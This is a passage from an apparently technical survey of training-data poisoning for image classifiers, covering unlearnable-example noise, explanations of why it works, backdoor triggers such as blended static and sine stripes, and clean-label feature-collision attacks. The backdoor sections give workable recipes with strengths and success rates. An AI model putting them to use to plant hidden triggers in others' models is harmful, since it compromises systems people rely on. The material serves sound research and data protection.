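The noise is computed without reference to accuracy on clean images. The reasoning is that a network learns from its mistakes, so an image on which it makes no mistake teaches it almost nothing. With cross-entropy, an image pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength equal to one minus the probability the network already gives that class. The strength is 0.5 for an image at 50% and 0.01 for one at 99%. If noise can raise the probability to 99% before the network has learned what a dog looks like, the dog in the picture will contribute very little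 to training.

The procedure for CIFAR-10 has three steps.

1. The surrogate, a ResNet-18, trains on 10 batches of images with their current noise. This lowers the loss by changing the weights.
2. The program freezes the weights and goes through the whole training set, changing the noise on each image to lower the loss further.
3. It measures how many of the perturbed images the surrogate still gets wrong. If the share is above a threshold, it goes back to the first step.

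The second step uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of computing perturbations:

$$n_i \leftarrow \text{clip}_b\Big(n_i - \alpha\; \text{sign}\,\nabla_{n_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i),\, c_i\big)\Big)$$

For every pixel value, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves it by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. Huang, Ma and colleagues limit the total change to 8 levels, set $\alpha$ to a tenth of that limit (0.8 levels), and take 20 steps. A value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after ten steps, and clipping holds it there.

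The loop ends when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images, when there seems to be nothing left to learn. The surrogate must not train for too long between rounds of noise, presumably because it would learn the real content of the pictures and the loss would fall without the noise. Huang, Ma and colleagues therefore limit it to 20 batches at a time for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, and 100 for ImageNet.

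This version gives every image its own pattern, while the other uses one pattern per class, so that all dogs carry the same noise and all cats another. The program adds the current dog pattern to one dog picture, updates the pattern with a single PGD step, and uses the result on the next dog. Taking only one step per picture keeps the pattern from fitting that picture too closely. The loop also stops earlier, when the error falls below 10%. A fifth of the training set was enough to compute the patterns, which the researchers then added to every image.

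Using one pattern for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes means computing 30,720 numbers, compared with 154 million for one pattern per image, so it is much faster. Huang, Ma and colleagues put the computing time for class patterns at about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for one pattern per image. But class patterns are easier to expose. Huang, Styborski and colleagues point out that anyone can average all the pictures of a class to recover the noise they share, and then remove it.

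If the 60% figure is accurate, the loop can run for only a few rounds. Twenty PGD steps on every image take about as many gradient calculations as 20 passes of ordinary training, and the normal run on CIFAR-10 was 60 passes long. In those few rounds the surrogate would train on only a few dozen batches, so most of the drop in loss would have to come from the noise.

To test the result, Huang, Ma and colleagues perturbed every image in a training set, trained new networks on it and measured their accuracy on clean test images. The figures below are for ResNet-18 trained on the images without and with the noise.

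| Training set | One pattern per image | One pattern per class | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% | 1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% | 1% |

The ImageNet row is not directly comparable with the others. Its noise budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit. To save time, the researchers computed per-image noise for a fifth of the pictures and trained only on those, which explains the lower starting accuracy.

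Noise shared across a class lowered accuracy more than per-image noise on three of the four datasets, and brought it close to chance. The gap was large on CIFAR-100, where a model trained with per-image noise still classified nearly 15% of images correctly. Guessing among 100 classes would give about 1%, so the model had learned something from the images.

The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate. With one pattern per image, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to about 19% for ResNet-50 and 20% for DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between its layers. It fell to 29% for VGG-11, an older and simpler design.

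Someone can compute the noise without having the images they want to spoil. Huang, Ma and colleagues computed a noise pattern for each class using ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They then matched ImageNet classes to CIFAR-10 classes by eye, using the golden retriever pattern for dogs and the zebra pattern for horses. Three networks trained on the resulting images scored around 10%. The networks learned some useful features in the first pass through the data. The researchers suspect this happened because ImageNet's classes are narrower than CIFAR-10's.

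The researchers also varied the size of the pattern. A 16 × 16 patch of class noise, covering a quarter of the picture at a random position, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.19%, nearly as low as noise over the whole picture did. With an 8 × 8 patch, accuracy was 87.23%. When they made two sets of class patterns and gave each image a pattern from one of the sets at random, accuracy was 25.41%, so owners who compute their noise separately would lose some of the effect but keep most of it.

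### Error-maximising noise

The second method uses adversarial examples, the perturbed images that attackers normally use to fool trained models. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) put these images in the training set instead and kept their correct labels.

The surrogate first trains on clean images in the ordinary way, and its weights $\hat\theta$ then stay fixed. For each image, the maker looks for the noise that raises the surrogate's loss as far as possible:

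$$\max_{\|n_i\|_\infty \leq b}\; \ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x_i+n_i),\, c_i\big)$$

PGD again computes the noise, with a plus sign in place of the minus. Because the surrogate no longer changes, the problem has no outer level, and the noise for each image is a small, separate calculation. An owner with a suitable trained model could perturb one photograph without touching any others, although one photograph would hardly affect the accuracy of a large model.

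A variant chooses the mistake in advance. The maker fixes a rule $g$ that assigns a wrong class to each class, for instance frog to every dog, and lowers the loss for that wrong class:

$$\min_{\|n_i\|_\infty \leq b}\; \ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x_i+n_i),\, g(c_i)\big)$$

The image is still labeled as a dog in the training set. Although the attacker chooses a class, this is an availability attack, not a targeted one.

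Fowl and colleagues report that their noise was substantially more effective than earlier poisoning methods meant to let owners release a dataset safely, and they published a poisoned copy of ImageNet so that others could study it. Their result seems to contradict that of Huang, Ma and colleagues, who had tried error-maximising noise a few months earlier and found that it barely affected the trained network when each image had its own pattern. Using one pattern per class worked better, but the network still reached 50% accuracy at its best point in training, so a developer who stopped there would have kept a partly useful model.

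Liu and colleagues trace the disagreement to the number of PGD steps. Huang, Ma and colleagues used 20, and Fowl and colleagues found that the noise works as a poison with 250. The extra steps give the program more time to find a pattern that fits its objective within the same limit on the size of the noise. Twenty steps are usually enough to fool a trained model, so it's a little surprising that they aren't enough here.

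For all of CIFAR-10, the extra steps take 12.5 million gradient calculations, two and a half times as many as a training run of 100 passes, and the surrogate needs its own training run first. By this count, error-maximising noise takes several times as much computation as error-minimising noise. Both are slow to compute for large images. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found them so slow on a 100-class part of ImageNet that they computed them for only a fifth of the images.

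### Why opposite objectives both work

The two methods seem contradictory only because they measure error on different surrogates. In the first method, the surrogate trains on perturbed images while the noise is being computed. In the second, the surrogate has already learned from clean images what dogs and frogs look like. An image that is very hard for the second surrogate can still be easy for a new network with random initial weights.

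If the class chosen for dog pictures is "frog", PGD adds to each picture a faint version of the details that the surrogate has learned to associate with frogs. The developer's network then trains on thousands of these pictures labelled "dog", so it learns to associate frog details with that label and tends to classify clean photographs of frogs as dogs. The version without a chosen class probably works in much the same way, since the easiest mistake will often be the same across dog pictures, such as classifying them as cats.

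Fowl and colleagues tested this idea by relabeling each perturbed image with the class that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog with frog noise became a "frog". A person would call these labels wrong, but the relabeled images were still effective for training. The noise must therefore contain real information about the wrong class, and combining that information with the original label ruins the model.

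A network that learned only this swap would get every clean image wrong and score 0%, compared with 10% for guessing. Fowl and colleagues measured about 6% on CIFAR-10 for the variant with a chosen class, while two later comparisons measured about 12% and 23% for error-maximising noise. The scores stay above zero probably because each picture labelled "dog" also contains an actual dog.

Error-minimising noise is updated together with a surrogate model until the surrogate can predict the label from patterns in the noise. These patterns don't have to resemble another class, and may never occur in real photographs. A network trained on them has little basis for classifying clean pictures, which lack these patterns.

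Huang, Ma and colleagues explained their result somewhat differently. They argued that with one pattern per image there is no explicit link between noise and label, and that the noise works because a network ignores examples on which its error is already low. On this view, high-error examples should contribute more to learning, which would explain why their 20-step noise failed. The success of the 250-step version counts against this as a general explanation, since lowering the surrogate's error is evidently not the only way to spoil an image. Both kinds of noise help a model predict the training label but are misleading or absent on clean pictures, which is why later researchers treat both as shortcuts.

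Other objectives work too. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) keeps the first method's alternating loop, and its surrogate still trains to lower the loss on perturbed images. But the noise is chosen to minimise the mutual information between the features that the network extracts from clean images and those it extracts from perturbed ones. Reducing this shared information should limit what a model trained on the perturbed images learns about clean ones. This objective is closer to the noise maker's goal than either of the 2021 objectives, though it is still a substitute for the two-level problem.

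### How far accuracy falls in common tests

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each group trains its networks slightly differently. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested nine kinds of noise the same way, training a ResNet-18 for 100 passes with ordinary crops and flips on datasets in which every image was perturbed. On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy fell from 93.86% to 32.53% with error-minimising noise and to 12.45% with error-maximising noise. Their settings label the error-maximising method TAP, which usually refers to the variant with a chosen wrong class, so the 12.45% may be for that variant. They left out noise that repeats one pattern across a class because it is easy to remove, so the 32.53% is for noise with a separate pattern for each image.

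The error-maximising method is clearly stronger by these figures, but Fang, Li and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they ran the same two methods on the same kind of network in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*.

| Test | Unaltered | Error-minimising | Error-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Huang, Styborski and colleagues | 93.86% | 32.53% | 12.45% |
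| CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% |
| CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues | 76.27% | 1.60% | 13.75% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, Huang, Styborski and colleagues | 77.66% | 6.32% | 8.18% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, Fang and colleagues | 80.66% | 1.26% | 9.10% |

Including the original result of 19.93%, the three figures for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 span 19 percentage points. Nobody has explained the spread, but details of training may account for some of it. Huang, Styborski and colleagues mention that their choice of crops and flips raised clean test accuracy, which they take as a sign that it partly protects against some of the methods. The noise also differs from run to run because it depends on a surrogate with random starting weights. A difference of 10 points between two methods in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

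The drop on ImageNet in Huang, Styborski and colleagues' test is also smaller than it looks. They seem to have trained on the perturbed fifth alone, while the 77.66% appears to come from training on the full set. In Huang, Ma and colleagues' experiments, training on a fifth of the same 100 classes gave only about 60% accuracy even without noise.

Fang and colleagues thought that earlier methods might do better if they took clean accuracy into account. They added a term that pushes the surrogate towards giving every class the same probability, as in random guessing. With ordinary training, their noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 12.71%, only slightly below the 13.20% for plain error-minimising noise, and it was slightly weaker on the other two datasets. They also changed how the surrogate trains, to make the noise harder to defeat, so these results don't isolate the effect of the new term.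 The original noise had already brought accuracy close to the level of guessing, which left little room for improvement.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues' comparison also includes a version of error-minimising noise built to withstand adversarial training (18.91% accuracy) and several patterns made without a surrogate (10% to 27%). One method, designed to disrupt self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, had almost no effect on ordinary training with labels, and the ResNet-18 still reached 93.59%. That noise had the same budget of 8/255 as the error-minimising and error-maximising kinds, which lowered the network's accuracy by 61 and 81 percentage points.

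## Why such small noise dominates what is learned

When noise stays within the usual size limit, the damage it does to a trained network depends on how thousands of tiny changes correlate with one another and with the labels.

### How small changes add up

Suppose someone draws a pattern for dogs by picking +8/255 or −8/255 at random for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, then adds that same pattern to every dog. No single change is visible, but on the 0–1 brightness scale the whole pattern has a Euclidean length of

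$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

A program can measure how much of the pattern a picture contains by multiplying each pixel value by the pattern's sign at that point (+1 or −1), adding up the products and dividing by $\sqrt{3072}$. The result is the picture's position along the pattern's direction. Adding the pattern raises it by 1.74, or slightly less when some values hit the ends of the brightness range.

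Whether 1.74 is a lot depends on how much unaltered pictures vary along that direction. If we assume their standard deviation there is 0.1, the patterned dogs sit more than 17 standard deviations away from everything else, and a dividing line halfway between would almost never be wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.25, which is roughly the spread of a single pixel value in CIFAR-10 and probably nearer the truth for a random pattern, the line would still be wrong only about once in 4,000 pictures.

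But the direction of the change matters a great deal. Brightening every value by 8/255 also gives a change of length 1.74, but photographs already differ in brightness. If their average brightness varies by 0.1 from picture to picture, their positions along this direction vary by $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$, and a rule based on brightness would be wrong about 44% of the time.

Fresh random noise of the same size is even less useful as a cue. Its signs agree with the dog pattern at about half the values and disagree at the rest, so the contributions mostly cancel. Whatever the picture shows, the noise typically moves it only 0.03 along the dog direction, and is as likely to move it down as up.

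In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random noise reached 94.11% accuracy, compared with 94.45% on unaltered pictures. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) instead drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every picture in that class, within the usual limit on noise size. Their ResNet-18 reached 10.03%, about the same as guessing. The noise was random in both cases, but repeating it within each class ruined the model.

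### Noise as a shortcut

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. A collection is linearly separable if such a classifier can label it without error. Noise that repeats one pattern per class is linearly separable almost by definition, but it's much less obvious that noise computed separately for each image should be.

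Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested this by training simple classifiers on the perturbations alone, each labelled with the class of the picture it came from. They used error-minimising and error-maximising noise, as well as noise from DeepConfuse, which trains a generator against a classifier, and NTGA, which uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

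| Material to be labelled | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |
| Error-maximising noise, no chosen class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximising noise, chosen wrong class | 100% | 100% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 100% |
| NTGA | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies are on the classifiers' own training data. A classifier with enough weights could score well by memorising that data, but a linear classifier has only 3,072 weights per class here, too few to fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 perturbations.

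Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise works as a shortcut. They compared it with a known fault of recognition models, which learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them and then fail when the grass is gone. The noise is fainter than grass, and it lies on top of an animal that the network could have learned from instead.

Separability might still have been a by-product of the optimisation, while something else caused the harm. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues made patterns that were separable but had very little other structure. They assigned each class a corner of a many-dimensional cube and scattered points around it, one for each picture. They copied each coordinate of a point into an 8 × 8 block of pixels, arranged the blocks into an image, and scaled it down to a length of about 1.30. The procedure uses no photographs and no surrogate model.

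These synthetic patterns lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. Making the patterns took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10.

The blocks turned out to be essential. When Yu and colleagues generated a separate number for every pixel value, the patterns were just as separable, but accuracy stayed high under ordinary random crops and flips. A block still mostly overlaps itself when a crop shifts the picture by a pixel or two, whereas a pattern that changes at every pixel doesn't. So separability is enough only if the pattern also survives training. (The random class patterns of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had no blocks and still worked, perhaps because a pattern that never varies within its class is easier to learn in all its shifted versions.)

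### One pixel, or a rule for neighbouring pixels

If any easy cue works, it needn't be spread over the image. The one-pixel shortcut changes the same pixel in every picture of a class. The pixel can take any colour, so this breaks the budget of 8/255, but turning one pixel from black to white is a change of overall length $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$, almost exactly the length of the dog pattern above. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 15.35% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on such pictures.

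Autoregressive noise starts from random values, and each further value is a weighted sum of its neighbours, with a different set of weights for each class. The perturbations for two dog images look nothing alike, but they follow the same rule. Making them requires no surrogate model, because the rule is chosen rather than optimised.

A linear classifier can't do much with this noise, because if a pattern obeys the dog rule, its negative does too, and any weighted sum that scores the first high scores the second correspondingly low. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, can do much better. A filter holding the dog weights can predict each value from its neighbours and compare the prediction with the actual value, and the two always match on a dog's noise.

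Sandoval-Segura and colleagues confirmed both points. They fitted a linear classifier to perturbations from a range of methods, and its accuracy was at or close to 100% for nearly all of them. For autoregressive noise it was 39.58%, below the 53.88% they measured for the clean images, yet this noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. They add that a two-layer convolutional network can separate the autoregressive patterns, and they suggest calling effective noise simple rather than linearly separable.

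That seems right, but it makes the shortcut account less definite, because whether noise is simple depends on the network being trained, whereas anyone can check whether it is linearly separable before training.

### Noise from a linear classifier

If a linear cue is usually enough, a deep surrogate wastes computation. Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, therefore uses only a linear classifier as its surrogate.

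They first train the classifier $f$ on the clean pictures and then fix its weights. For each picture $x$ with label $c$, they look for a pattern $\delta$ within the budget that minimises

$$0.9\;\ell\big(f(\delta),\,c\big) + 0.1\;D\big(f(x-\delta)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $D$ measures how far the classifier's output is from giving every class the same probability. The first term makes the pattern alone look like a dog to the classifier. The second makes the picture with the pattern subtracted look like nothing in particular. The picture that goes into the training set is $x-\delta$.

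Subtracting a dog-like pattern from every picture of a dog cancels the evidence the linear classifier used, and it also leaves the negative of that pattern in each picture. A network trained on these pictures should learn to identify dogs by the negative pattern. Clean photographs of dogs lack it and, if anything, contain the positive version, which presumably makes the network less likely to label them correctly.

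PIL lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100. Making the CIFAR-10 noise took about 40 seconds, compared with about 1,650 for error-minimising noise and 40,000 for error-maximising noise. Yu and colleagues had timed those two methods at roughly 3,500 and 4,100 seconds, so the figures depend heavily on the program and settings. PIL is much faster by either set of timings.

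Liu and colleagues also tested directly what the trained networks had learned. They took perturbations from random training pictures, added them to test pictures, and checked whether the network named the class that the perturbation came from. With PIL, it did so for 96.36% of the test pictures, regardless of what they showed, but it recognised only 22.42% of its own training pictures once the noise was removed. With autoregressive noise, the network named the perturbation's class for 99.52% of test pictures. These results are strong evidence that the networks had learned to classify pictures by their noise.

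The test failed for one method, however. With a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, the network named the perturbation's class only about 18% of the time, even though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier separates this noise perfectly. So noise can contain a simple cue and ruin the model without the model having learned that cue in a form that carries over to another picture. The damage may come from the way the noise combines with the particular picture it is added to.

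Liu and colleagues draw a broader hypothesis from the success of PIL, that noise of this kind forces a deep network to behave like a linear model, which lacks the capacity to learn what animals look like. Only this account predicts something about the shape of the trained function, namely that making two changes to a picture should alter the output by about the sum of their separate effects.

The experiments didn't measure this directly but used a stand-in, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which amounts to a single PGD step that raises the loss. This step does the most damage if the network is nearly linear around the picture. When half of the training pictures carried PIL noise, a step of one level lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained only on clean pictures. All eight kinds of noise tested increased the drop, by 10 to 25 points.

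A simpler reading of these numbers is that a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns is easy to disturb with them, whether or not those patterns are linear. Autoregressive noise produced nearly the largest increase in the comparison, 25.15 points, although a linear classifier can barely use it. This suggests that the FGSM test detects reliance on fine detail, and that the linearisation hypothesis still needs a separate test.

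### What the network learns besides the noise

On a strict reading of the shortcut account, a network that can solve its task from the noise learns nothing from the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layer of a trained network, which chooses the class. The earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, stayed fixed while the new last layer was fitted on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If the features contained nothing useful, the new layer would do no better than one fitted on top of an untrained network, which reached 35.97% accuracy.

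| Noise in the training pictures | Accuracy as trained | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| One-pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Synthetic separable (Yu and colleagues) | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |

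A model's final accuracy is evidently a poor guide to what its features contain. The two kinds of noise that led to the lowest accuracy also left the most useful features. With error-maximising noise, the features kept improving throughout training, which fits the earlier finding that this noise contains real details of other classes. With autoregressive and random patterns, the features were best in the first few passes through the data and then deteriorated. These networks first learned something about the pictures and then lost it as the noise took over, so the noise doesn't always dominate from the start.

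The right-hand column somewhat overstates how useful the features are, because it gives the best result from any point in training. It also doesn't show that a scraper would gain much. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch on only 5,000 clean pictures gave 82.6% in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 68.8% in Liu and colleagues', so anyone who has the clean pictures needed for the new layer could do about as well without the protected ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues are more concerned about privacy. An owner who wanted to keep her pictures out of a model altogether hasn't done so if the model's features still draw on them.

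### The mutual-information account

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, starts from a result that the shortcut account does not explain. Linear classifiers trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 still label more than 30% of clean pictures correctly, while deep networks drop to around 10%. If the damage came only from a linear cue, linear classifiers should suffer most, because they are best suited to learning such cues.

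The paper instead proposes that the harm comes from a loss of mutual information between a network's features for a clean picture, $g(x)$, and those for its perturbed version, $g(x+n)$. The paper's own noise is designed to reduce this mutual information. In a linear classifier, the features are the pixels themselves, so a change of eight levels can't alter them much. A deep network can amplify a small change from layer to layer until the two sets of features have little in common. Unlike the other explanations, this one therefore predicts that depth makes the harm worse.

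The researchers tested a range of networks on CIFAR-10. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from 1998, and the two-layer network has no convolutions.

| Noise | Two-layer network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.15% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising | 32.50% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| Error-maximising | 55.78% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 56.75% | 73.33% | 17.41% |

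The trend matches the prediction, but the networks in the table differ in more than depth. The two-layer network can't slide a filter over the picture, which is enough to explain why it misses an autoregressive rule. A vision transformer, a large modern design without ResNet's convolutional layers, reached 24.21% with error-maximising noise, more than twice the ResNet-18's score.

Mutual information is difficult to measure because features have hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers projected the features onto random lines and averaged the estimates. The average was 0.712 for clean pictures, 0.640 for pictures with error-minimising noise and 0.587 for pictures with error-maximising noise. Across ten kinds of noise, the loss of information and the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that both losses put the ten kinds in the same order.

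That correlation depends heavily on two extreme cases, harmless random noise and the paper's own method. Without them, it falls to 0.57 over eight methods, which could easily be chance. Random noise also fits the account poorly. It removed about half as much information as error-minimising noise did (0.038 compared with 0.072), but it lowered accuracy by only a third of a percentage point, compared with 70 points.

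The theory is more useful as a recipe. Assuming that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud, the researchers prove a bound of the form

$$I\big(g(x);\,g(x+n)\big)\;\leq\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log\det\Sigma_c\big] + \text{terms they treat as fixed}$$

where $\Sigma_c$ describes the spread of the perturbed pictures' features within class $c$. A tighter cloud lowers the bound. Their noise, MI-UE, accordingly pushes the features of all perturbed dogs in the same direction and away from those of other classes. It lowered the ResNet-18 to 9.95% and still left it at 10.49% with the budget halved to four levels. It also worked on the two-layer network, which fell to 17.82%.

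This result is impressive, but it doesn't favour the mutual information explanation over the shortcut explanation. Noise that makes all dogs look nearly identical to a network is an effective shortcut, and the loss of shared information in the network's features may just be a result of learning that shortcut.

### Where the accounts come apart

The most telling case is error-maximising noise in a two-layer network. Yu and colleagues found that such a network labels this noise almost perfectly when it has the noise alone. When the noise is on the pictures, the table above shows hardly any harm. A pattern can therefore be trivially easy to separate in isolation and still be no shortcut in practice. (*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* describes error-maximising noise as poorly separable, which contradicts the other two studies unless it refers to the perturbed pictures.)

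The brightness example suggests that this is because a pattern is a good cue only if the pictures themselves vary little along its direction. A shallow network has to work with the variation already in the pictures, but a deep convolutional network can learn filters in its early layers that suppress a photograph's smooth content and keep the faint detail, which makes the pattern stand out.

An experiment by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, fits this explanation. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ordinary photographs, froze two of its four blocks of layers, and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 with autoregressive noise. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was only 12.41% when the last two blocks were frozen, but 79.27% when the first two were frozen and so could no longer learn to pick out the noise.

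## Noise that makes the model learn one chosen response

Adding noise to every training picture can ruin a model, but adding a pattern to a small share of them can leave its general accuracy intact. The model still has to learn features such as ears and fur to label the other pictures, and it learns the pattern as well. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor. A related method makes the model misread one particular picture.

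### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor attack through training data has four steps.

1. The attacker picks a target class and a pattern, the trigger.
2. The attacker mixes the pattern faintly into some training images that carry the target label.
3. The developer trains the network in the ordinary way. The pattern is a shortcut for the altered images, but the other images lack it, so the network also has to learn from their content.
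4. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to a picture of something else, and the network assigns that picture to the target class.

The trigger in BadNets was a visible patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also tried one that looks like television static. They drew every value of the pattern at random between 0 and 255, kept that one pattern, and blended it into faces:

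$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the face, $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is the pattern's strength. At $\alpha = 0.2$, blending a pixel value of 100 with a pattern value of 200 gives 120. A pixel can change by up to 51 levels, far more than the usual limit of 8. Chen and colleagues still found the static hard to notice at this strength, although a Hello Kitty picture blended in just as strongly was easy to see.

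Their collection had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They blended the static into another 115 faces, labelled all of them as one chosen person, and trained a face recognition network from scratch. When they added the static to other faces at $\alpha = 0.5$, the network identified 97.43% of them as the chosen person, counting only answers with a probability above 0.85. Its accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the poisoned images.

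At a strength of $\alpha = 0.2$ during use, the trigger worked on 53.74% of faces, but at 0.1 it worked on only 1.83%. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training set, where somebody may look for it, and make it much stronger when using it.

Starting from a network already trained on clean faces did not protect against the noise trigger. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network, 11 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate of 99.86%. The cartoon trigger became harder to plant and took 1,154 pictures to reach 92.70%. Perhaps the fixed earlier layers respond to static differently than to anything in a normal face, which would make static an easy cue for the last layer to learn.

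### Keeping the labels correct

The poisons of Chen and colleagues carry wrong labels, so anyone who looks through the chosen person's folder will find strangers in it. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, removed that clue by altering only pictures that already belonged to the target class. For German traffic signs, their trigger was a sine wave across the picture:

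$$v(i,j) = \Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{m}\right)$$

The program adds $v(i,j)$ to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. With a strength $\Delta$ of 20 levels, $f = 6$ waves and $m = 32$ columns, this produces soft vertical stripes about five pixels apart. Barni and colleagues call the stripes almost invisible.

They put the stripes on 20% of the training pictures of one sign, about 200 of the 16,000 training pictures in 16 classes. Then they added stronger stripes to test pictures of other signs. For four different target signs, the success rate was between 26% and 73% with the weakest stripes and between 78% and 93% with the strongest. These rates overstate the attack's success across all classes, because each is an average over only the seven of fifteen classes that were easiest to fool. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 95% in every class.

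Barni and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must alter about ten times as many pictures as one who changes them. The loss function may explain why, because an image has less influence on training as the network becomes more confident of its label. A stranger's face labelled as the target might have a probability of 0.01 for that label, which gives it an influence of 0.99 (one minus the probability), and the static is the only thing that such faces have in common. A striped speed-limit sign with the correct label may soon reach a probability of 0.95 from its content alone, which leaves an influence of 0.05, and only part of that goes towards learning the stripes.

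Altering more pictures stops helping at some point, because the attacker wants the pattern to be sufficient for the target label but not necessary. If every picture in the class has the stripes, the network may rely on them alone and fail to recognize signs without them. In that case, the backdoor has become the class-wide noise of an availability attack.

Using correct labels was harder on larger images. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) adapted the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues to ImageNet without changing any labels. The pattern had to be strong enough to see, and then any Gaussian noise set off the trigger, not just the planted pattern. Chen and colleagues had reported that other patterns never set off their trigger, but they had used faces and wrong labels. A trigger this general is hard to keep secret, since an ordinary grainy photograph might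 set it off.

### Feature collision

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one existing picture, such as a photograph of a particular fish, and wants the future model to classify it as a dog. This needs no trigger. The attacker can alter some training pictures of dogs, but not the fish photograph or any labels.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by making a dog picture that the network's later layers could hardly distinguish from the fish. With $g$ for the features a network computes, $t$ for the target fish and $b$ for the original dog, the poison $p$ is

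$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|g(x)-g(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term moves the image's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. People therefore label the poisoned image "dog". A network trained on it has to move the boundary between the classes until the poisoned image is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up on that side too because its features are almost the same.

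Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poison image. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. Limiting the change in each pixel value to two levels didn't reduce the success rate.

The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, as the researchers acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could always fit the poison. The attacker also knew the fixed part of the network exactly, which is realistic only when the developer builds on a public model.

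When all the layers can learn, a single poisoned image fails. The early layers change until the network represents the poisoned dog as a dog again, while its representation of the target fish stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues instead used 50 poisons made from 50 different pictures, each with a faint copy of the target (30% opacity) laid over it. The network can't easily separate so many varied poisons from the target, so training moves the target into the wrong class along with them. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. But the network started from pretrained weights, and a 30% overlay changes the image much more than the usual limit allows.

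### Gradient matching

A network trained from random weights is harder to poison with feature collision. The method never succeeded against a ResNet-18 in a benchmark of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures altered by up to eight levels. On the same benchmark, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) succeeded in 45% of attacks by targeting the training steps instead of the features.

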